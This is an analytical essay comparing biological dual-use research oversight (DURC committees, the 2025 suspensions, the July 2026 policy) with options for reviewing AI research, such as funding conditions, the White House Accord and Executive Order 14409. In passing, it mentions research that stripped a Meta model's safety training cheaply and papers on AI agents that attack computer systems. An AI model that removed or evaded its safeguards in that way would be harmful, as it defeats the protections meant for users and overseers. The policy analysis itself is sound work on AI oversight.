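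Greene and colleagues suggest ways to improve the review process. Committee members could write down their views privately before discussing a project, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the others. Forms could require reviewers to describe who might be harmed and how, which would show where they disagree. Committees could receive standard background facts, such as how often projects of a given kind succeed or how many people have the skills to misuse a technique. Where experts agree, their view could become a default rule. For instance, reviewers recommended stronger security for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, so a committee might require it for all work on psychoactive drugs unless the scientists ask for an exception.

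Better facts will not settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues suggest following the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a level of risk so low that almost everyone would accept it and then requires the precautions needed to reach it. They admit that misuse of research is much harder to model than a reactor accident. Their most practical idea may be to make precautions cheaper, because reviewers who disagree about the danger can still agree to a safeguard that costs almost nothing. They have not tested any of these remedies.

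### Whether AI reviewers would agree more

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with AI papers. The nearest equivalent is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI in mental health.

Three experts in that study rated the safety of AI responses. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. They agreed least about boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where a high score from one rater tended to go with low scores from the others. The raters held different views of what AI should do, so clearer instructions might not have helped much. However, three raters is a very small sample, and the study looked at advice to patients rather than misuse.

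Experts also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose their top three concerns from 24 kinds of risk. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random. People with different priorities could still agree that a particular paper is dangerous, but they would probably disagree about what a committee should look for. A broad definition of misuse leaves that decision to the committee.

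Who sits on a review committee could matter a great deal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people seek it out. Either way, a committee of ordinary machine-learning professors would probably start from a different position than one of safety researchers.

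The first assessment will also be uneven if authors make it, as scientists did under the 2014 procedure. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Although such work is clearly dual use, authors acknowledged this in only 31 of the papers (57%), and in 48% of those 31 they reported no countermeasure. Some authors may have thought the dual use too obvious to mention, but a committee that relied on their statements would not know that.

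### Whether tests can replace opinion

Supporters of AI review can reasonably reply that reviewers can test a finished model instead of guessing, and that two laboratories running the same test in the same way should get similar scores. Tests can also show when experts are wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 biosecurity and biology experts predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Testing then found that it already had, so a committee of those experts might have agreed with one another and still been wrong.

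Two reviewers could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether language models make an attack more likely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It adds that the advantage may be much smaller in a physical laboratory, where people need practical skill.

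The researchers who ran that experiment faced a similar decision about their own paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They recognized that publishing it might draw attention to a way around the need for expertise, but decided that hiding the evidence would do more harm by holding back safeguards. That seems reasonable, but it was a judgment about consequences, which a capability test could not have settled.

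People who try to calculate the risk face the same difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it as desirable but "not feasible" to derive the risk directly from a model's capabilities with a formula, because the connection is too complex. Instead, experts are trained in forecasting and then estimate the risk at each level of capability, while experienced forecasters question their reasoning. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a related study of ransomware, experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes as capability rose beyond anything yet observed. Language models playing the part of experts did not show this pattern, so a regulator that used them to save money might not notice how uncertain human experts are.

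Tests can still make decisions more consistent if a regulator sets the test, the threshold and the consequence in advance. Experts would then argue once, when setting the threshold, instead of in every committee. The list of agents worked in much the same way. Someone had to judge that anthrax belonged on it, but thousands of scientists could then apply the list without repeating that judgment. However, a badly chosen threshold would produce the same mistake everywhere.

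This works for a model that reviewers can run. For a paper that describes a method, or a proposal for research not yet done, AI reviewers would be in much the same position as the 18 biologists and biosecurity specialists with their packets. A funder or conference could find out at little expense how well they would do by giving 20 prospective reviewers the same ten papers, including a few plainly harmless and a few plainly dangerous ones, and comparing their answers before making anyone's decision binding.

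## Researchers' resentment and the claim to legitimacy

When two committees could easily reach different decisions about the same project, the scientist who gets the stricter one needs some reason to accept it. Supporters of DURC oversight say that it has that kind of standing, and critics answer that researchers resented it. Both sides are arguing about legitimacy, but the word covers at least three things:

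- acceptance, which means that the researchers under the rules find them reasonable and comply without much policing;
- fair and open procedure, which means that the rules are public, the reviewers have no stake in the outcome, scientists can appeal, and outsiders can learn what the reviewers decided;
- public trust, which means that voters and politicians believe the system protects them.

A system can have one of these without the others. Virologists would probably like a committee of their peers that met in private and approved everything. A ban that politicians imposed after an outbreak might please the public and appal scientists.

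People in this dispute often talk past each other because they mean different things by legitimacy. Supporters who want to adapt institutions "that people already accept" mean acceptance by scientists. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers microbiologist who thought the ferret experiments should never have happened, cares more about public trust. He told Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, that oversight "needs to come from the public and policy makers" because pathogen researchers would otherwise disregard the public interest. Marc Lipsitch's criticism was about procedure. He otherwise liked the 2024 policy, but complained to Zimmer and Mueller that the government would not publish details of the risky research it evaluated under it. Showing that biologists were content with their committees would not address either concern.

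### What biologists objected to

Researchers who disliked DURC oversight might have objected to the burden, to vague rules, or to having anyone else judge their work. More staff could reduce the burden and better drafting could clarify the rules, but no redesign would satisfy people who object to outside review itself.

Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, give the fullest account of the burden. They talked to researchers, biosafety staff and others affected by the 2014 policy. Apart from staff time, complying cost most institutions little, since most already looked for dual-use research through their biosafety committees. Complaints were mainly about delay and irritation. Scientists who worked with listed agents already faced reviews of biosafety and animal care, and some resented "yet another review". At one university,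 a new experiment sometimes had to wait for the next scheduled meeting because committee members were too busy to hold an emergency one. A delay of a few months, though short by the standards of science, can make a young researcher miss a grant deadline or a tenure decision.

Ebright thought the burden had to be small because so few projects would need oversight. Holtcamp reports two NIH studies that support this. In a first screening, one flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports as having dual-use potential. The other flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations as possible DURC, and on closer inspection found that none of those flagged could readily be used to harm the public.

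But these percentages understate the work, because a committee has to read the harmless projects too. Berger and colleagues found that some institutions reviewed every project proposed by anyone who worked with a listed agent. At one of them, fewer than half the projects went on to larger committees for discussion, and only some of those turned out to be DURC.

Researchers can also easily blame DURC oversight for burdens that came from the separate select agent rules. One scientist estimated that administrative work took 20% to 25% of his time under those rules. Nearly everyone who worked with a listed agent was subject to both systems, so a general complaint about biosecurity paperwork is weak evidence about either one.

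Botulinum toxin makes it possible to separate the effects of the DURC policies from those of the select agent rules. Berger and colleagues explain that amounts below one milligram were exempt from the select agent rules but not from the DURC policies. Of the researchers who used such small amounts, 5 of 10 at one university and 9 of 10 at another left their university's programme for exempt toxins because of the DURC policies. They had used the toxin as a laboratory tool, and either found a substitute or changed their research.

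This is the best evidence that DURC oversight drove people away from legitimate work, and it shows that the harm from a false alarm can go beyond paperwork. But it comes from 20 researchers at two universities, and Berger and colleagues present their cases as illustrations rather than a representative sample. Biosafety staff at both universities guessed that so many people left because they were less used to biosecurity rules than researchers who worked with select agents.

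Administrators noticed less harm. In the 2024 survey by Gillum and colleagues, biosafety professionals rated the DURC policy's effect on research from 1 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive). Those at academic institutions gave it an average of 3.00, which is neutral, and those at government institutions gave it 3.57. The academic respondents rated the difficulty of administering the policy at 2.96 out of 5. They were less satisfied with financial support for DURC oversight, which they rated at 2.13, compared with 2.87 for the select agent programme. However, biosafety professionals run the system and may not hear from a scientist who quietly switches to another toxin.

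Vagueness seems to have caused less trouble under the 2014 policy than it did later, probably because the list of agents settled most cases. Berger and colleagues describe one university that disagreed with NIH about which of its projects the policy covered. After several rounds of discussion, the two sides reached a shared interpretation, which helped them agree about new proposals.

### How much control scientists would accept

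Some scientists objected to the review itself. Biosafety staff told Berger and colleagues about researchers who were offended by the suggestion that their work might be DURC, or who disliked having to defend its value to a committee. A few stopped doing experiments with listed agents to avoid the review.

The largest survey of scientists' attitudes is the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), conducted among American life scientists in 2007. Nearly one in six respondents reported changing their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Respondents also said which measures they would support.

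| Measure | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Lead scientists make the first assessment of their own work | 87% |
| Scientific societies have codes of conduct | 82% |
| Grant applicants attest that they have considered dual use | 60% |
| Journals have policies on dual-use research | 57% |
| Institutions review proposals with dual-use potential before submission | 41% |
| The federal government increases its oversight | 26% |
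| Restrictions apply to publishing findings with dual-use potential | 21% |

Most respondents accepted that scientists should worry about misuse. Support for measures fell as the decision moved from the scientist to someone else, and it was lowest for limits on what scientists could publish. The 2014 procedure began with the scientist's own assessment, the most popular measure in the table, but an institutional committee and a federal agency then took over the decision.

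The National Research Council warns against generalizing from the survey because so few of the scientists contacted responded. The survey also took place five years before the first DURC policy, so the scientists were describing what some of them expected to dislike. They might have changed their minds after a few years of mostly routine committee meetings.

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports a similar pattern in discussions with more than 40 Swiss academics. Most participants thought that researchers' responsibility to society went beyond what the law required. But they also thought life scientists were the best people to judge the security implications of their own work, and they were sceptical of all formal controls, including a code of conduct.

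Journal editors seem to have been more indifferent than resentful. Holtcamp describes a survey by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues, who contacted 400 life-sciences journals and heard from 155. Only 12 of those (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term. A journal that almost never receives such papers has little reason to write a policy, so the small number of policies is weak evidence of opposition.

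Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, give little weight to scientists' objections. They point out that scientists, like most special interest groups, prefer to regulate themselves, and argue that independent review should be a condition of federal funding. In Germany, an ethics council that advises politicians recommended a national law on DURC, while leading scientific bodies preferred to expand the role of research ethics committees. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, concludes that such professional self-governance falls short.

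Scientists' preference for self-regulation is not evidence that self-regulation works. But their complaints about delay and unclear wording are different, because they are based on experience and a regulator can check them.

### The suspensions of 2025

Ebright told Holtcamp in 2012 that after the first major laboratory accident with an engineered pathogen, the public and politicians would react harshly against biomedical research as a whole, not just the few projects that needed oversight. His prediction looks rather good now, though the reaction came without a proven accident. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, but the suspicion that it came from a laboratory was enough to make risky virus research a political issue.

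Scientists were less divided than the public argument suggested. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* looked at the groups that formed on either side of the gain-of-function debate in 2014 and found their positions "remarkably similar". Some scientists had signed up to both. According to Zimmer and Mueller, scientists who had warned against impeding useful virus research were largely optimistic about the merged policy of May 2024, and so were some of the government's critics.

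This may be partly because scientists had feared something worse. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reported that the policy was narrower than the previous year's proposal, which had alarmed many of them.

Despite that broad acceptance among experts, President Trump's executive order of May 2025 set the policy aside before it took effect. Some researchers welcomed the order, and Lipsitch expressed cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Several other experts worried that the order's wording was broad enough to stop valuable research that was not very risky.

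In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would terminate funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend funding for the rest. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that scientists had until the end of the month, less than two weeks, to say whether their grants complied.

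NIH then suspended the more than 40 awards, overruling staff who had proposed a shorter list. Treatment Action Group counted about half as involving tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Because tuberculosis was not a listed agent, these scientists had no earlier DURC committee decision to cite when officials called the work dangerous.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to the director of NIH on behalf of 40 organizations that were "alarmed" by the suspension of research "long recognized as essential to public health". The suspensions continued after the July 2026 policy came out. They also covered antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute.

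Supporters of the life-sciences model can fairly call this a political failure that the committees did nothing to cause. But one purpose of an oversight system is to reassure politicians enough that they leave acceptable research alone, and by 2025 DURC oversight no longer did that.

### Reactions to the July 2026 policy

The health department praised the policy it would have to carry out, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some people outside government also approved. Vangie Dennis, a nurse and consultant, told Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the policy reduced risks "while maintaining support for scientific research".

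Most of the published reactions from scientists were critical, but few rejected oversight itself. ASM (2026) said it supported "a robust oversight process for pathogen research", but objected that the definitions were broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was ambiguous, and the penalties were high. These objections reinforce one another. A scientist can live with a vague rule if breaking it leads to a conversation with a committee, but that is much harder if she could lose five years of federal funding, even if that penalty is meant only for deliberate falsehoods.

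ASM also opposed the ban itself, an objection that clear definitions in the agencies' guidance would not resolve. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a prohibition on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. ASM's opposition is not surprising, because it represents microbiologists, some of whom will lose money under the ban.

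Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, told Infection Control Today that before the government set up another committee, people needed to know what gap it would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table".

NIH has since taken a more open approach to a related set of rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) published a draft biosafety policy in August and gave the public two months to respond. The agency had already held six regional listening sessions and collected comments online. The draft would extend the rules to all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research". If biologists accept this policy more readily, the consultation may have helped, but so may the lighter rules most of them would face.

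### What agencies kept from the public

Outsiders could learn how DURC review was supposed to work, but little about its results. GAO found that the health department's agencies had published the number of projects but not the outcomes of their DURC reviews or the precautions that followed, although they had reported the outcomes and precautions to the White House as recently as December 2024.

The secrecy was only partial. The department publishes short descriptions of the four projects that went through P3CO review, and since June 2025 NIH has expected institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings. But GAO also recommended in 2023 that the department reveal more about who carried out P3CO reviews and what expertise they had, and the department had not done so by December 2025.

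Officials gave GAO fairly weak reasons for not publishing more. Food and Drug Administration officials said nobody required them to. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited security and proprietary information, which are good reasons to withhold the details of an experiment but not totals. But they and officials at ASPR, the preparedness office, supported releasing general information about the reviews. When GAO recommended publication, the department neither agreed nor disagreed, and said it would ensure transparency once a new policy was in place.

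GAO argues that publishing this information would increase public trust. That is plausible, but GAO did not test it. Critics already use the ten projects that NIH flagged in 2012 as evidence that the system did little, and more figures like that might have reduced trust further. But if the government had published its decisions every year, with reasons, defenders of the system would have had a record to show Congress by 2025. Publishing totals would also avoid adding to the stigma that individual researchers complained about.

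### Whether resentment means that the system failed

People often resent rules that work, so some critics are wrong to infer from researchers' resentment that oversight failed. A committee that stops a scientist from doing an experiment she has planned for a year will annoy her whether or not the experiment was dangerous. Acceptance is not always a good sign either. Universities found the 2014 policy easy to adopt largely because it required what many were already doing.

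The case of the botulinum researchers shows how hard it is to interpret such evidence. A neuroscientist who lost a useful tool would see their departure as a harm, while a safety officer might see it as a success because fewer laboratories now kept the toxin. The gain in safety was probably slight, though, since the government had already decided that such small amounts did not need the security rules for select agents.

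A better version of the critics' argument is that the 2014 procedure relied on scientists to report their own work, so it depended more on their goodwill than a system with inspectors would. A professor who thinks the review is an insult has a motive to decide, in a doubtful case, that none of the seven experimental effects applies, and her university might never find out.

Nobody has shown that this happened often. Berger and colleagues describe researchers who avoided listed agents, which was legal, but none who hid what they were doing. But interviews are a poor way to discover concealment. An audit of projects that nobody flagged would be a much better test, particularly if it compared universities where researchers liked the committee with those where they did not.

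The critics' inference therefore fails as it stands. Resentment does show where a voluntary or self-reported system is likely to be weak, and a better design could fix the delay and duplication that researchers complain about. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends a streamlined review for low-risk projects and a fuller one for the most worrying, partly to reduce "oversight fatigue".

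### How AI researchers have reacted to review

Machine-learning researchers have some experience of rules like these. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. Some researchers welcomed this, but others complained that they had no training in predicting social effects, or that theoretical papers had none worth predicting. The next year the conference replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors say whether they have discussed possible harms and, if they haven't, can explain why.

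ICML, another leading conference, began requiring impact statements in 2024, but it offers a standard sentence for papers with nothing particular to report. Researchers are unlikely to resent a requirement they can meet by pasting in a sentence, but it also seems unlikely to stop anyone from publishing something dangerous.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers who had published at top machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publication. They seem more favourable to review than the biologists, but they were asked about review by institutions in their field, not by a government. The survey also dates from 2019, before impact statements became compulsory, so most respondents had probably never had to wait for such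 a review. No large survey seems to have repeated the question since.

AI researchers' opinions may have changed a lot as models have become more capable. A new survey should ask about specific procedures, such as a 30-day wait or a committee with the power to demand cuts, because people easily support "review" when they can imagine whatever version they like.

### Who would bear the burden in AI

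Academics have reason to fear that the burden of review would fall mostly on them. Funders and conferences can make a university laboratory comply because it usually needs public grants and conference papers, but a company can often do without both. Large companies also have lawyers and policy staff to fill in forms, while in a small academic group a doctoral student would probably do that work.

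Reviewers can also easily mistake safety researchers' defensive work for dangerous work. A lighter review for low-risk projects would help most academics, but it would do little for safety researchers whose work was placed in the strictest category. Safety researchers would also probably answer questions about misuse more candidly than most, and in a badly designed system their candor would lead to extra delay.

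The burden might still be worthwhile. If a safety researcher finds an easy way to disable a widely used model's safeguards, a short delay in publication could give the developer time to respond. Delay achieves less if the model has open weights. A fixed waiting period would apply in both cases, and researchers would have good reason to resent it in the second.

AI researchers would start with less experience of oversight than most biologists had in 2014. NIH introduced its first guidelines for recombinant DNA research nearly 50 years ago, and biologists who worked with dangerous pathogens had long been used to committees and inspections. Most AI researchers have never needed a committee's permission to run an experiment. In that respect they resemble the 20 scientists who used traces of botulinum toxin, 14 of whom left.

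### Whether AI oversight could borrow legitimacy

Biologists' acceptance of their oversight system would therefore be of little use to an AI committee, which would have to win AI researchers' acceptance by being quick, clear and right often enough for them to notice. The committee could rely even less on public trust in the life-sciences system, which had lost much of that trust by 2025. The label "dual-use research of concern" might still impress officials who know its history, but some of them would remember that a president set the system aside.

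Fair procedure is easier to copy. An AI funder could adopt the 2014 rules on conflicts of interest and appeals almost word for word, and hold a public consultation like those NIH has held on biosafety. It could also publish how many projects it reviewed, delayed and refused each year, which the health department never did for DURC.

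## Existing institutions and whom their rules reach

The strongest argument for the life-sciences model is that American research institutions already have people and procedures that an AI funder could use to apply a copy of the 2014 rules. They have review committees, trained staff, standard forms, an officer who deals with the funder and a routine for reporting to it. Many built their DURC committees on biosafety committees, which date from NIH's 1970s rules on recombinant DNA. A funder could ask these institutions to start reviewing AI research within months, while a new regulator would first need a law, a budget and a staff.

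Most institutions were already looking for dual-use research before the 2014 DURC policy, and many did more than it required. In the 2024 survey by Gillum and colleagues, 52% of academic respondents said their workplace reviewed experiments that the policy did not cover, such as those with unlisted agents, compared with 27% of respondents at for-profit companies (12 of 44). A university committee that already reviews more than the policy requires might agree to review AI papers too.

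But the offices behind these committees are often small. Of the 392 respondents who gave the number of biosafety and biosecurity staff at their institution, 168 (43%) reported two or fewer. Reviews that went beyond the policy were reported by 20% of respondents from one-person offices, compared with 56% of those in teams of five or more. Many universities would therefore have to hire staff before their committees could take on a new field.

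### What the committees can judge

Biosafety staff spend most of their time preventing accidents. About 70% of the respondents who described their working time spent at least three-quarters of it on biosafety. Only 17 of 295 spent that much on biosecurity, which deals with theft and misuse.

A biosafety committee can judge whether a laboratory can contain a virus, whether its staff are properly trained and whether its freezers are secure. Its members would lack the expertise to assess a paper on removing a language model's safeguards. They would have to estimate how far the method improves on published ones, whether it would work on other models, and how much skill and computing power someone would need to misuse it.

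The new federal rules do not fill this gap. The US Government requires the members of an institutional review entity (IRE) to have expertise in the life sciences. It lists 13 fields from which the new national review body will draw its members, including cybersecurity but not machine learning. The body can add other fields it considers relevant.

Much of the procedure, including the annual checks and record-keeping, would carry over more easily. Some of the precautions the July 2026 policy mentions, such as cybersecurity, limits on physical access and controls on sharing information, would also suit a laboratory that stores a dangerous model.

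A university could appoint computer scientists and security specialists to a separate AI panel. Nearly all of the panel's expertise would be new, and the existing system would supply only the forms, meeting schedule and administrators. Reusing these would save time, but supporters who talk about adapting institutions that already work imply that much more would carry over.

### What a funding condition can compel

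Oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC) binds institutions because they want federal money. Suppose three laboratories each plan to make a flu virus spread more easily between mammals, and the result could cause a serious outbreak.

The first laboratory has applied for a federal grant, and the July 2026 policy forbids the agency to pay for the work. The second is at the same university but has money from a private foundation. The university must report the project to its main federal life-sciences funder once a year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop the work. The third belongs to a company that has no federal funding, so the company does not have to report the project. The policy only warns such companies that failing to adopt similar oversight may affect their chances of getting federal money later. Other laws, including the select agent rules, may still apply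 to all three.

The US Government concedes in the policy's first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by American entities would require "additional statutory action". A group of agencies will explore what to do about privately funded work.

The government could have been stricter with the second laboratory. NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would cover all laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. An AI funder could write its grant conditions the same way, so that they also cover a university's privately funded AI research. Such conditions would not bind the third laboratory, because a company that does not want a grant has no reason to accept them.

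Institutions that do take federal life-sciences money face demanding new duties. By 16 January 2027 they must set up an IRE, name an official responsible for DGOF research, begin annual training and keep a record of everyone who accepts the policy. The official must certify that applications for federal funding are accurate and truthful, and agencies will monitor compliance "under penalty of law". At a university that submitted 2,000 applications a year, the official would have to certify about eight every working day, which leaves little time to check each one.

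It is not yet clear which institutions must meet these requirements. CITI Program, which provides research compliance training, points out that one part of the policy requires a committee only where federally funded research could be DGOF, while another requires one wherever there is any federal life-sciences funding. Under the broader requirement, a small college with a single plant genetics grant would need a committee of at least five people.

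A whole institution, as well as a scientist, can lose grants and face the bar of up to five years, and agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. These penalties can follow a failure to recognize and report dangerous research that nobody had expected, as well as lying.

Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. Under that law, a university or other recipient that knowingly makes a material false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, on top of any future grants it loses. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

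Conditions like these can make an institution create a committee, keep records and turn down some projects, but they cannot make the committee good at recognizing danger. Their force also depends on how much the institution needs the money. Five years without federal biology grants would devastate most medical schools, but a company with one small grant could give it up.

### Where AI research happens and who pays for it

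Companies now build over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Quartz reports that the United States released 50 notable models in 2025 and China released 30. If the industry share was the same in both countries, fewer than five of the American models came from universities, government or nonprofits.

Federal AI funding is also small compared with private investment. The government requested $3.1 billion for AI research, according to ExecutiveGov's account of a federal progress report covering 2020 to 2024. Quartz puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, about 90 times as much. Private investment also pays for data centres and sales staff, so the gap in research spending is smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion.

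Of the $3.1 billion, $1.9 billion was for "core AI", which NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, defines as work with a primary emphasis on AI. The rest was for projects mainly about something else. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* lists the largest planned core budgets for the 2025 financial year:

| Agency | Planned core AI funding |
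| --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $494 million |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | $314 million |
| NIH | $309 million |
| Department of Defense | $233 million |
| Department of Energy | $187 million |
| Department of Agriculture | $104 million |

Agencies may have spent less than they planned, and these totals do not separate university funding from company funding. Under these plans, NIH, the agency with the most experience of DURC oversight, would fund only about a sixth of core AI research. It planned to spend another $808 million on AI within other kinds of projects, most of them presumably biomedical. The infrastructure that supporters cite is therefore concentrated at an agency that funds relatively little research on AI itself, and NSF would matter more for overseeing that research.

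The government's plans for AI may slightly widen the reach of a funding condition. According to Scientific American, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 but that agencies would spend $5 billion on AI in science. But much of that money will probably go to scientists who use AI rather than to people who develop new AI methods.

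### Which AI research a condition would reach

A condition on federal grants would miss most leading models, but it would reach a large share of American academic papers. Academics still write most AI papers, and research universities usually have federal grants, even if a particular project has none. Reaching academic work matters because a dangerous method can cost very little to develop.

The rules would not reach nonprofits funded by private donations, which do a good deal of the research on AI safety. One of them, Palisade Research, helped develop the method for stripping a large Meta model of its safety training for less than $200. Start-ups without government contracts and hobbyists who modify open-weight models at home would also fall outside the rules.

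Federal contracts give the government some leverage over the big companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the July 2026 policy on biology already covers contracts as well as grants. But the government mostly buys finished products and services from these companies, and they could do without the money far more easily than a university. The government also wants their models, so ending its purchases would hurt both sides.

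American funding conditions reach almost no research abroad. China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to United Nations University. An American condition could apply to a foreign laboratory that wanted an American grant, but most Chinese laboratories have never had one. China's own government would have more influence. Quartz cites an estimate that Chinese government investment funds have put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, so a funding condition from Beijing might reach companies that an American one could not.

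### Levers for companies

Because grants give the US government little control over the companies, it has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including any risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they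 find.

The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, but nothing in Mascellino's account suggests a penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations wrote to the Senate to ask for mandatory independent audits. They welcomed the companies' earlier commitments to transparency but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The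 same objection applies to the Accord, though its public deadlines and named signatories will make it easy to see which companies have hired an auditor.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns the period before a model's release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

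The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. The threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because of the biological information it could provide would not meet it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA both help set the standard and make the final decision on which models meet it. The tests are classified, so developers cannot examine them. The life-sciences system had a similar fault, since NIH funded most of the research whose risks it judged. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which AI companies do not pay, run the tests and leave the decision to the NSA. It estimates that this would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year.

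Members of Congress have proposed three laws that would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the administration already does, which suggests that companies may feel less free to refuse than the executive order implies. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

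None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Most of that Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately.

State and European laws already bind some of the same companies. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, wherever the provider is based.

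| Lever | Whom it reaches | Who checks | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding condition, as in the July 2026 biology policy | Institutions with federal money | Local committee, then a national body | Loss of funding for up to five years |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | NSA | Voluntary |
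| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Independent organizations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, blocked releases and liability |

### What a DURC-style committee would add

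A DURC-style committee would add very little to the oversight of a model that a large company is about to release. An auditor or government evaluator who can test the model will learn more than a five-person committee reading a research plan. A company that honours the Accord will also have an internal team and a board committee, and a DURC-style committee of employees would mostly repeat their work.

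The 2014 procedure's duty to notify an outside agency, even of projects the committee had cleared, would still be worth copying. Under the Accord, as Mascellino describes it, the internal team and the auditor report to the company's own board. Requiring companies to send the government a short notice of each decision, including decisions that a model was safe, would probably do more good than adding a committee. If the SAFE AI Act passed, government evaluators would already be working inside the companies, and the notices would matter less.

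A committee could add more when the danger comes from a paper. The Accord, the executive order and the three bills are about models. A company could satisfy all of them and still publish a method that made other people's models more dangerous. Some companies review their papers internally, but none of these measures clearly requires them to.

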